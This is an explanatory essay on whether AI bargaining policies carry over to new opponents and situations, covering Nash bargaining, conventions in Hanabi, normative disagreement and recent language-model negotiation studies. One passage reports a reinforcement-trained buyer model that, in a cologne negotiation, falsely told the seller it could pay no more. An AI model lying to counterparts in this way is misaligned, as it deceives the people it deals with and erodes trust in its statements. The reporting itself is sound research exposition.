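# Whether bargaining behaviour learned by AI systems in one setting generalises to new opponents and situations

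## Bargaining, learned policies and what it means for behaviour to carry over

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and states over borders. Researchers now train AI systems to bargain, mostly through practice. A system negotiates thousands of times against copies of itself, a fixed opponent or a varied population, and a training procedure adjusts it according to the results. It may later face opponents, goods, stakes or rules that were not part of its training. Some of what it learned may carry over and some may not. It is easy to misjudge which, because a system can behave exactly as it did in training and still do much worse.

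### The bargaining problem

Suppose a lamp-maker can make a lamp for 40 and a customer will pay up to 100 for it. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, but the maker would like a price near 100 and the customer a price near 40. This is a bargaining problem because several agreements would benefit all parties, but the parties disagree about which to choose. The limits of 40 and 100 are the parties' reservation prices, the lowest price a seller will accept and the highest a buyer will pay. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here the maker makes no lamp and the customer keeps the money, so each gains nothing.

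A sale at any price creates the same total gain, 100 − 40 = 60, and the price determines only how the two parties split it. At a price of 55, the customer gains 45 and the maker 15. A party's surplus share is the fraction of the total gain it captures, so the customer's share is 45/60, or 75%, and the maker's is 25%. In general, with buyer's limit *b*, seller's limit *s* and price *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use these definitions in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* to score language models that haggle over second-hand and retail goods.

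In their negotiations, as in most real ones, neither side can see the other's reservation price, so neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If the customer's budget were 30, no price would suit both sides, and the right outcome would be no deal. This is true of about 35% of the negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues' sampling rule generates. A high deal rate, meaning the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is good when both sides can gain, but when they can't, every deal leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal. A deal rate therefore means little unless one knows which negotiations it counts.

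*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) lists conditions that a reasonable agreement should satisfy. No other available agreement should be better for both parties. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they would choose some agreement from a wide set of possibilities, they should still choose it from a narrower set that contains it. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions and gives the same agreement whatever scale is used to measure each party's satisfaction. The rule is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the lamp, the product is (100 − *p*)(*p* − 40), which is 675 at a price of 55 and reaches its maximum, 900, at 70, where each side gains 30. The Nash price depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the maker has time for only one lamp and another customer has already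 offered 60, she still gains 20 if she fails to agree with the first customer, and the Nash price rises to 80.

Nash assumed that two highly rational people are equally skilled at bargaining and each fully know what the other wants. Trained systems may not meet any of these assumptions, so his solution is more useful as a benchmark for judging their results than for predicting them.

The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to a single offer. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, they divide it that way, and if the other rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who counted on that would offer next to nothing. But in the first experiment, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran in 1982, proposers offered 37% of the sum on average and a third of them offered half,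 according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. When the players returned a week later, the average offer was 32%, and responders rejected 5 of 21 offers. Rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment, since the responder gives up money to deny the proposer a larger amount. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) found some willingness to do this in all 15 populations it covered, so the behaviour is not limited to students in rich countries.

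These findings about people led Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems, to ask whether AI systems trained by interacting with one another would bargain as people do. This would include punishing those who seem to act unfairly, even when doing so reduces the punisher's own payoff. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda the center published in January 2020, Clifton also asked whether such systems would be predicted better by classical game theory, which assumes players maximise their payoffs, or by behavioural game theory, which starts from how people actually play. Clifton reviewed standard explanations of war between rational parties, but allowed that trained systems might follow a mix of heuristics that no simple set of goals describes. Clifton was concerned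 that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the parties become more capable. Today's experiments can help address that concern only if behaviour in the training games has some bearing on behaviour elsewhere.

### What a policy is and where it comes from

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to its next move. A person could write one by hand for the lamp customer, such as offering 45, adding 5 after every refusal and stopping at 70. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) define a policy more generally as a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each available action. In most of the systems that researchers now train to bargain, this function is a neural network, a calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A language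 model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Given a description of the lamp, a budget and the conversation so far, it produces the next reply.

Training changes the policy's adjustable numbers, which usually stay fixed afterwards. The agent can still treat opponents differently, because its input includes their earlier moves. For example, the same policy can yield to a stubborn seller and press a hesitant one.

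A policy returns a move for every possible history, including histories unlike any in training. Training directly shapes only the moves for the histories it visits. Many different policies can make the same moves in those histories and different moves elsewhere, so good results in training do not show which of these policies the agent has learned. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether its behaviour carries over.

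The most direct way to produce a bargaining policy is imitation. For language models, this means supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that can already write learns to reproduce example negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues generated examples by having two copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1 bargain with each other, and they kept a filtered selection of the transcripts. They split each negotiation, typically five to ten turns long, into one exercise per turn, with everything before that turn as the input and the turn itself as the correct answer. Training then adjusted a smaller model, Qwen3, to make the correct answers more probable. Profit affects this process only through the choice of transcripts. If the demonstrators open with a high price, the imitator will tend to do the same, whether or not this is profitable against the opponents it will face.

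Reinforcement learning trains an agent directly on profit. The agent negotiates, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to make moves that led to higher reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer whose reward for a deal was its budget minus the price, divided by the distance between its budget and the seller's cost. For the lamp, this is the surplus share, which is 0.75 at a price of 55 and 0.5 at a price of 70. A negotiation without a deal earned 0, and an offer above the budget ended the talks with a reward of −1. When the budget was lower than the seller's cost, every possible deal had a negative reward, so walking away was the best result available.

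A reward at the end of a conversation does not show which sentence earned it. Liu and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues both handle this with a method that compares repeated attempts at the same negotiation. Because the policy gives probabilities, repeated attempts differ. Suppose four attempts to buy the lamp earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.375, so the method makes the wording of the two attempts above it more probable and the wording of the two below it less probable. It then repeats this with another product. In the version Bergemann and colleagues describe, every word of an attempt gets equal credit or blame.

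Liu and colleagues tracked their buyer's behaviour during training. At first it opened close to its full budget. Within a dozen iterations it had learned to open much lower, and soon it opened so low that negotiations deadlocked. It learned only later to use the concessions and persuasion that turned low openings into deals. Reinforcement learning can also entrench habits with no obvious use. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained several language models as sellers. One small model, trained in unusually large steps, came to begin 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate".

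An agent learning to bargain through reinforcement learning needs an opponent. In self-play, it negotiates with copies or earlier versions of itself. This requires no human effort, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. But the reward then measures only how well the policy does against itself, and two copies that change together can settle into patterns that don't work with other opponents. Bergemann and colleagues cited this danger when they chose a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for the reinforcement learning stage of their training. A fixed opponent also keeps the relation between moves and rewards steady, which makes learning easier, but it exposes the agent to only one style of bargaining.

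Training with a population of agents is a compromise between the two. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) first trained a set of agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. They then froze these agents, kept some half-trained versions so that skill levels varied, and trained a new agent with all of them.

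### New opponents and new situations

An agent can face a new opponent or a new situation. In a new-opponent test, the item for sale, the budget and the rules stay as they were in training, but the seller is different. In a new-situation test, the seller is the same, but the negotiation might cover a lease with six separate terms, allow only three offers, or include a rival buyer. *Situation* here means everything about a negotiation except who the opponent is: the goods, stakes, rules, number of parties and available moves.

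The distinction between new opponents and new situations is somewhat artificial. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. A policy receives both as input. A seller who never lowers the price and a rule that forbids lowering it can produce identical histories, and a policy that sees only the history will treat them identically. The distinction is still useful in practice because experimenters can change one while holding the other fixed, and when they do, agents often cope with one change but fail at the other.

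*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a later version of Leibo and colleagues' test suite, places agents in a familiar physical setting with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar others. Zhang and colleagues varied both the setting and the other agents. In one of their tasks, two agents move around a grid with two goal squares and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Every training method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Agents trained on a single layout failed once the goals moved, whether they had trained with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a population. An agent trained in self-play across many layouts coped with new goal positions, but its score dropped when its partner was new. When partner and positions were both new, it earned about half as much as the agent trained across many layouts with a population of partners.

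The two agents in that task share every reward and so have nothing to bargain over, which means we can infer little about bargaining from the size of these effects. The design does carry over to bargaining, since it scores agents separately on each kind of novelty and on the two combined. Practice with variety in one respect did not prepare the agents for novelty in the other.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and tested them against two buyers absent from training: Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6-Terra, a later OpenAI model. Terra is clearly closer to the training opponents than Sonnet is. An average over the two buyers can hide a large gap between them, as it does for the small seller that often used the phrase "I appreciate". On a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's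 best possible contract, training raised that seller's mean score by 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Sonnet. For other versions of the same small model, the gap was between 0.032 and 0.079. Tabacof and Joglekar caution that with only one buyer from each family, they cannot tell whether such a difference reflects the family or the individual model. The new situation they tested was also only mildly new. They trained on eight commercial domains and held back a ninth, the sale of a used car, in which the goods were different but the negotiable terms had the same structure.

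When a test changes several conditions at once, a single score is hard to interpret. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a demanding test for a seller who deals with several buyers at once. The test widens the range of the buyers' budgets, lets buyers choose their first offers freely, draws each buyer at random from a pool of three models, and raises the number of buyers from three to five and the seller's message allowance from seven to nine. A seller that does well has handled all these changes together, but if it does badly, we can't tell from the score which change was responsible. The buyers are also less varied than a pool of three models suggests, because all three are snapshots of one buyer at different stages of a single training run.

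### Skill, disposition and convention

"The behaviour carried over" can mean at least three things, and one can be true without the others. An agent may keep its *skill*, the ability to get good results for itself in bargaining. It may keep a *disposition*, a stable tendency in how it bargains, such as opening high, rejecting unfair offers or carrying out threats. Or it may keep a *convention*, a shared way of choosing among agreements, which works only if the other party uses it too.

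Bargaining skill can carry over to a new situation even when habits do not, and a skilled negotiator often has to change its habits. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five language models, each of which played both buyer and seller against all five. The most successful was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of its remaining surplus per round. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other buyer, though its rate was only modestly lower, at 47%. It captured the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 77.0% as seller and 47.2% as buyer. When a gain was possible, it reached a deal 95.6% of the time as seller and 98.0% as buyer. It needed no shared convention with its opponents, because haggling over one price does not require a prior understanding of what is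 fair. The tournament did not train o3, so the results cannot show where its skill came from.

In the opposite case, a disposition carries over to new opponents but good results do not. Suppose an agent always demands 75% of a surplus worth 1 and gets 0 if the opponent refuses. Among lenient opponents, 90% of whom accept, it earns 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 on average. This is better than demanding half, which could never earn more than 0.5. Among firmer opponents, only 50% of whom accept, the same agent earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If 95% of these firmer opponents would accept an even split, demanding half would earn 0.475. The larger demand would then be better only if more than about 63% of opponents accepted it, and an agent that learned among lenient opponents had no reason to learn that threshold.

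Researchers often calculate surplus share over completed deals only. By that measure this agent scores 75% in both populations, even though its deal rate falls from 90% to 50%. Average payoff can also hide differences in behaviour. An agent that demands 95% of the surplus and is accepted by half of all opponents earns 0.475 on average, the same as an agent that offers an even split and is accepted by 95%. Equal performance in two settings is therefore weak evidence that an agent behaves the same way in both, and establishing a disposition requires looking at the agent's moves. Tabacof and Joglekar did this for opening turns, against buyers that were absent from training. Their untrained sellers named at least one contract term in the first turn in between 0.4% and 26.0% of negotiations. After training, two of the larger sellers did so in 76.6% and 99.7%. These two sellers clearly used a learned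 opening habit with unfamiliar buyers. They also scored higher than before training, but Tabacof and Joglekar could not tell whether the habit was the reason.

A convention can carry over where there is little skill and no common style. Stastny and colleagues discuss a game in which two players each choose B or S without consulting. If both choose B, they receive 4 and 1. If both choose S, they receive 2 each. If their choices differ, both get nothing. One defensible principle is to maximise the total, which favours B. Another is to maximise the worse-off player's payoff, which favours S. Nash's product is largest when both players follow a fair coin they can both see, choosing B on heads and S on tails, which gives them averages of 3 and 1.5. In the lamp sale these principles hardly conflict, since the total is 60 at any price and both equal gains and Nash's product lead to a price of 70.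 In this game each principle favours a different outcome, and the rules don't determine which to use.

Two agents from separate companies that both follow the largest-total principle agree on B at once. Neither needs to be good at persuasion or at judging an opponent, and in a price negotiation one might be stubborn and the other soft. If an agent that protects the worse-off player replaces one of them, the new pair gets nothing in every round for as long as both stick to their principles, even though the remaining agent has not changed.

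Skill and disposition can, at least in principle, be studied in one agent at a time by observing it against a range of opponents, but a convention is a property of a pair of agents. If an agent always chooses B, self-play will never reveal a problem with this habit, because a copy has the same habit. Cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents, can show whether the habit depends on a matching partner. Low cross-play scores do not necessarily mean that either agent bargains badly, because each may do as well as the game allows with its own copies and still fail to reach any agreement with the other.

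## Conventions: why agents that agree with their own copies can fail with strangers

Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score a point only if they pull the same lever. An agent practises this game with its own copy, and at first both pull levers at random. When they happen to match, say on the fourth lever, reinforcement learning makes both copies more likely to pull that lever again. This leads to more matches there, until both pull it every time. Another training run may settle on the seventh lever. Both runs end with a perfect score, but an agent from one run never matches an agent from the other. If training is equally likely to settle on any lever, two separately trained agents have a 1 in 10 chance of being compatible.

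Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also studied a much harder game, the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to play them in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give only a few hints about colours and numbers, so it helps if a hint has an extra meaning that both players know. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the leading reinforcement learning method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. One agent had learned to hint a certain colour when it wanted its partner to discard the first card. Its partner, from a different run, took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

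The self-play scores did not show this problem. When Hu and colleagues added the task of predicting whether cards in the agents' own hands were playable, the self-play score hardly changed, from 23.97 to 24.09, but the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65. The problem also arose with another training method. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a tiny version of Hanabi, using an algorithm best known from poker. These runs also produced different conventions, and players with different conventions miscoordinated when paired.

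### Training for partners an agent has never met

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, stops the two copies from relying on arbitrary labels. In each practice game, each copy sees the levers in a different random order. "Pull the fourth lever" no longer works, because one copy's fourth lever may be the other's ninth, so training rewards only strategies that don't depend on the order. Suppose nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies trained by ordinary self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, which gives them a 1 in 9 chance of matching a stranger, or about 0.11 points on average. Copies trained by other-play settle on the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

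In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the original agents' cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and adding the prediction exercise raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play agent (15.75 points on average) than with a strong self-play agent (9.15).

Other-play requires the designer to know which features of a game are interchangeable, and these can be very hard to find. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) obtained competitive results without that knowledge. They simultaneously trained agents at successive levels, each learning to play well with the agent one level below.

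Players in these games do equally well under any convention they share. A player who has always pulled the fourth lever loses nothing by switching to the seventh if its partner does too, but in bargaining, switching conventions can leave a player with a worse deal.

### When the convention decides who gets more

Suppose a supplier's agent and a retailer's agent must choose between two contracts. Contract X gives the supplier 10 and the retailer 2. Contract Y gives each of them 5. Without a deal, both get 0. Other-play cannot help here, because swapping X and Y changes the payoffs. The agents can tell the contracts apart but have no shared reason for choosing one.

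Economists call a formula that turns everyone's payoffs into a single score a welfare function. It can serve as a rule for choosing agreements: pick the one with the highest score. Three familiar welfare functions give these results:

| Rule | Score of X (10, 2) | Score of Y (5, 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 12 | 10 | X |
| Largest smaller payoff | 2 | 5 | Y |
| Largest product | 20 | 25 | Y |

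Suppose the supplier's agent insists on X, the contract with the largest total payoff, and the retailer's agent insists on Y, the contract that gives the worse-off side the most. They get nothing, although either contract would have been better for both. This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. Each rule here happens to favour the agent that uses it, but if the agents swapped rules, each would insist on the contract that pays it less, and they would still get nothing.

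Even two agents with the same rule can clash if their developers measure payoffs differently. If one developer counts the retailer's gains in units half as large, X becomes (10, 4) and Y becomes (5, 10), and the largest sum now favours Y by 15 to 14. Nash's rule, which picks the largest product, does not depend on the scale and still favours Y, but it can leave one party worse off when better agreements become available. Stastny and colleagues compare four well-known welfare functions on five desirable properties, and none has all five, so developers can reasonably disagree about which rule is right.

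The list of possible agreements also matters. If the agents could sign a lottery between the contracts, the product would be largest with a one-third chance of X, which gives the supplier 6.67 on average and the retailer 4. An agent that proposes this lottery will fail to reach a deal with a partner that insists on Y, even if both maximise the product and differ only in whether they consider lotteries.

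### Separately trained agents in bargaining problems

Stastny and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this difficulty for agents that different developers train separately. They call it normative disagreement, meaning that the agents follow different principles for choosing among agreements that would benefit both. They also classify games to show where to expect it.

The levers are a case of pure coordination, where several outcomes are equally good and the players have no conflict over which to choose. In bargaining problems the players do disagree, but the problem can be symmetric, meaning that for every possible pair of payoffs, the reverse pair is also possible. If two outcomes have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), flipping a fair coin that both players can see treats the players equally, and every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores the players' identities,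 selects it. In asymmetric problems, such as the choice between X and Y, impartial welfare functions can select different outcomes, but they still exclude some demands. For example, none ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10), so a player who insists on (1, 11) cannot appeal to a defensible principle.

The classification also separates bargaining problems from simple social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation is hard to sustain in these dilemmas, but it is obvious what cooperating means. Research on cooperation between learning agents had concentrated on such games, and its successes might not extend to games with several competing ways to cooperate.

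To find out, Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two social dilemmas and two asymmetric bargaining problems. The dilemmas were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. One bargaining problem was a repeated version of the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) described earlier. The other was a new coin game in which two agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and the coin is worth more to one of them. Each agent can also act alone to collect a "disagreement coin" of its own colour. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff, but under a rule that also counts equality, the disadvantaged agent sometimes takes its own coin.

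Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. In the first, LOLA, each learner takes account of how its behaviour will change what the other learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat in which the agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishment when it detects cheating. The developer defines cooperation in this second method by choosing a welfare function, whereas LOLA has no built-in welfare function. Stastny and colleagues used the sum of the payoffs and an "inequality-averse" version, which subtracts a penalty when the payoffs are unequal.

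Each pair received a score from 0, for failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under whichever welfare function suited the outcome better, so a pair could score well by following either function. In the social dilemmas, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores were slightly below self-play scores when both agents had the same welfare function and far below them when the functions differed. LOLA agents, which were not given welfare functions, also had difficulty in the repeated (4, 1) and (2, 2) game. Different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed to cooperate when paired. A developer can therefore deploy an agent with a bargaining convention that arose in training without anyone choosing it.

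The tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game scored as follows in cross-play. "Either" means that the agent could switch between the two rules.

| Agent's rule | Partner uses sum | Partner uses inequality-averse | Partner uses either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two pairings with different fixed rules scored 0.12 and 0.92, so agents with different principles do not always fail. The scores probably differ because the agents have different roles. If the disadvantaged agent takes its own coin as compensation, a partner that maximises the sum mistakes this for cheating and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues observed such mistaken punishment. If the rules are swapped, the advantaged agent would allow compensation, but the disadvantaged agent never takes it, so no conflict arises. Two overly generous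 agents fail in the contract example because they must name the same contract, but in the coin game generosity does no harm.

These games were small, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which real negotiators rarely do. Stastny and colleagues also discarded some runs, including runs of the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game in which an agent told to maximise the sum learned the more equal outcome instead. The results show that competent cooperators can fail together because their conventions differ, but they don't measure how often commercial systems would.

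### Agents that can switch conventions

The agents marked "either" are what Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive. Such an agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner's behaviour fits a different one in the set, the agent treats this as a disagreement and picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set. This is a simple, hand-written version of a broader approach, in which an agent works out during the negotiation what kind of opponent it faces.

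The pairing that had scored 0.12 did better when just one of its agents became flexible. The score rose to 0.69 when that was the inequality-averse agent and to 0.91 when it was the agent that maximised the sum. Two flexible agents also scored 0.91. In the repeated (4, 1) and (2, 2) game, coordination failed only when no rule was acceptable to both agents.

A flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts both rules and its partner accepts only one, they end up with the partner's rule. Making both agents flexible does not remove the problem, because one can be more flexible than the other. Suppose the supplier and the retailer repeatedly choose at random between contracts X and Y. Whenever their choices differ, they get nothing and both draw again; once they match, they keep that contract. If each draws X half the time, they match with probability 0.5 and lose one round on average before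 agreeing.

If the supplier's agent instead draws X 90% of the time, the probability of a match is still (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.5. Agreement takes no longer, but 90% of agreements are now on X, so the supplier gains. The retailer's average payoff once they agree is only 2.3. If its agent responds by drawing Y 90% of the time, agreements are again split evenly between X and Y, and that average rises to 3.5. But the agents now match only 18% of the time and lose about 4.6 rounds on average. In a long relationship, the delay is worth it for the retailer. Both agents can still adapt, but they are now bargaining over who adapts, and each does better by adapting less than its partner.

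Stastny and colleagues show that clever design cannot entirely remove this trade-off. Two policies are in equilibrium if neither party could gain by changing its policy alone. Suppose two agents that follow X are in equilibrium, and so are two agents that follow Y. A supplier's agent built for X then cannot average more than 5 against a retailer's agent built for Y. If it could, a supplier in the Y pair would gain by switching to the X policy, and the Y pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the retailer cannot average more than 2. The mismatch therefore leaves the retailer worse off than under Y and the supplier no better off. To reach an efficient agreement with every kind of partner, an agent must make concessions that some partner could exploit. Developers who fear this may prefer rigid agents, but two rigid agents can make incompatible commitments.

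### Whether language models already share conventions

The agents in these experiments began with no knowledge of the world, so their conventions could come only from training. Language models are first trained on a large amount of human writing, much of it shared across developers. People who cannot communicate often coordinate on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out for reasons both sides recognise, such as an even split or a famous landmark. If models have learned the same focal points from this writing, separately developed models might agree without special training.

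Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. When models from different developers played one another in bargaining games, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% of what was at stake, even though the models differed greatly in how often they cooperated in other games. Two average demands in that range seldom add up to more than the whole. But the games between developers covered only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, and an even split is an easy focal point when both sides are in the same position.

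Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used a game in which the players' interests conflict. Two players at different places on a board separately assign each of several disks to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its new owner receives its value, but if they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. When OpenAI's GPT-oss played against recorded human choices, the two sides' payoffs totalled 60.8, compared with 51.5 for two humans. The model behaved much like a player who gives each disk to the nearest player, a rule that produced a total of 65.6 against the same kind of data. Two players who claimed every disk lost 41.6 between them. A language model can therefore use a visible cue that both sides recognise to settle a conflict of interest with people it has never met.

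Agents may also agree because they follow the same arbitrary cue. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired four Llama and Qwen models in a game where both players want to choose the same evening out, but one prefers opera and the other football. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on opera, whichever model had the role that preferred it. Opera was listed first, so the models may simply have favoured the first option. When the models played their own copies and reasoned before choosing, three of the four coordinated less well than without reasoning, one of them much less, as the player who preferred football began to press for it. The fourth coordinated better. A convention that works because neither side has considered its own interests may fail when the stakes give them reason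 to do so.

Models and people do not always find the same options salient. Aharon and colleagues gave models a task from an earlier experiment with people in Nottingham, in which players tried to choose the same prize as a partner from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People overwhelmingly chose money, and two randomly chosen people would match about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and would match about 54% of the time. Prompting them to choose the most distinctive option improved their coordination, but they then most often chose "win nothing". Models from the same family matched one another better than a mixed group did, which suggests that some of their conventions come from a particular developer's training rather than from the text they all share. Copies of the same model can also fail to coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), copies of Claude 3.5 coordinated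 almost perfectly by the end of a repeated game like the one with opera and football, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

Huh and Mohapatra (2025) found in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* that communication can help. They fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 3 in separate runs and let agents from different runs exchange two rounds of messages. The agents reached the intended outcomes in a game of the opera-and-football kind and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and both lose most if neither does. But in Chicken, messages alone had not been enough during training, and the successful agents also received instructions from a separate model acting as a rule designer. All the agents started from the same model and trained for the same objective, so the test did not include the kind of disagreement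 over principles that Stastny and colleagues studied.

Training on human writing is unlikely to remove such disagreements, because that writing contains arguments for all the competing principles. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two principles besides maximising the sum of the payoffs, the smaller payoff or the product. One is to make everyone equally satisfied, and the other is to ensure that nobody would prefer someone else's share. A division can satisfy either one and violate the other. Two models trained on the same arguments for X and Y may understand each other's position completely and still choose differently, especially if their developers have trained them further in different ways.

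The most encouraging result for language models comes from Hanabi, the game in which self-play agents had failed so badly with strangers. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had language models play it while keeping written notes from turn to turn. Teams made up only of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, with nothing like the earlier fall from 23.97 to 2.52. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it covers only one pair of models, and newer systems have overtaken both. The result may partly be explained by the models' lack of an elaborate private code. They scored far less with their own copies than the specialised agents did, and they had not practised together for thousands of games. It is not yet known whether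 they would stay compatible after intensive self-play.

Even a much larger Hanabi study could not settle the question for bargaining, because all Hanabi players receive the same score. A player who works out what its partner means by a hint therefore has every reason to go along with it. The retailer's agent can work out just as easily that the supplier's agent is bargaining for X. But the retailer would get 3 less from X than from Y, so understanding the supplier's convention does not give the retailer's agent a reason to adopt it.

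## New opponents: trained negotiators against counterparts they have never met

Haggling over a single price depends much less on shared conventions than choosing between contracts X and Y does. The buyer mainly has to find out how low the seller will go and stop pushing before the seller walks away. Bargaining skill should therefore carry over to new opponents here if it does anywhere. In April 2026, two research groups tested this by training language models against one opponent and then pairing them with another. One group's model kept a large advantage. The other group's models gained an advantage from imitation and kept it with new opponents, but lost it through further training.

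### A buyer that practised against one seller

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to bargain as a buyer against a copy of the same model that was not trained further. They used 930 products with price histories from Amazon, 802 for training and 128 for testing. Each side could send up to six messages. Software blocked any reply in which the seller accepted a price below cost, so the buyer could not learn to profit from a seller that mistakenly sold at a loss. When both sides could gain from a deal, the buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, or 0 if there was no deal.

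Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each. The buyer first turned to very low opening offers, then reached a deadlock that lasted from about iteration 12 to 20. The average reward stalled because a few excellent deals could not make up for the many negotiations that earned nothing. From iteration 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. Its opening offers then fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%. Liu and colleagues credit persuasive skills that the buyer had lacked during the deadlock. But their evidence comes from reading transcripts, and a better-timed series of offers could produce the same pattern.

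One example is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, received a counteroffer of $60, said $56 was its maximum and paid that, which left it with no gain. After training, it offered $10, then $25, then $30, and falsely said it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer captured 79% of the surplus.

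The seller's cost was the same in both conversations, but it asked for $60 after an opening offer of $50 and said it couldn't go below $30 after an opening offer of $10. If this seller usually bases its price on the buyer's offer, much of the price reduction comes from opening very low, and a seller that ignored the opening would be a harder test.

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on the 128 new products with five sellers. One was the training seller, and another was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never faced. The other three were copies of the training seller with an extra paragraph of instructions, which told one to beg desperately, another to insult and threaten the buyer, and the third to refuse almost every offer. The table gives the average reward, with the deal rate in brackets. The deal rates cover only negotiations in which both sides could gain.

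| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.766 (92%) | 0.013 (73%) | 0.402 (92%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 (75%) | −0.274 (61%) | 0.182 (91%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | −0.017 (59%) | 0.380 (89%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | −0.158 (35%) | 0.126 or 0.227 (64%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | −0.369 (1%) | −0.001 or 0.026 (7%) |

Two cells contain two rewards because Liu and colleagues report different figures in their main text and appendix. The trained buyer does better with either figure.

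### How much of the drop comes from a tougher seller

The trained buyer's reward fell from 0.766 with the training seller to 0.408 with GPT-5.4 as the seller. Much of this loss probably reflects a tougher seller rather than a failure to generalise, because GPT-5.4 as a buyer had not practised against either seller, and its reward fell by an even larger proportion, from 0.402 to 0.182.

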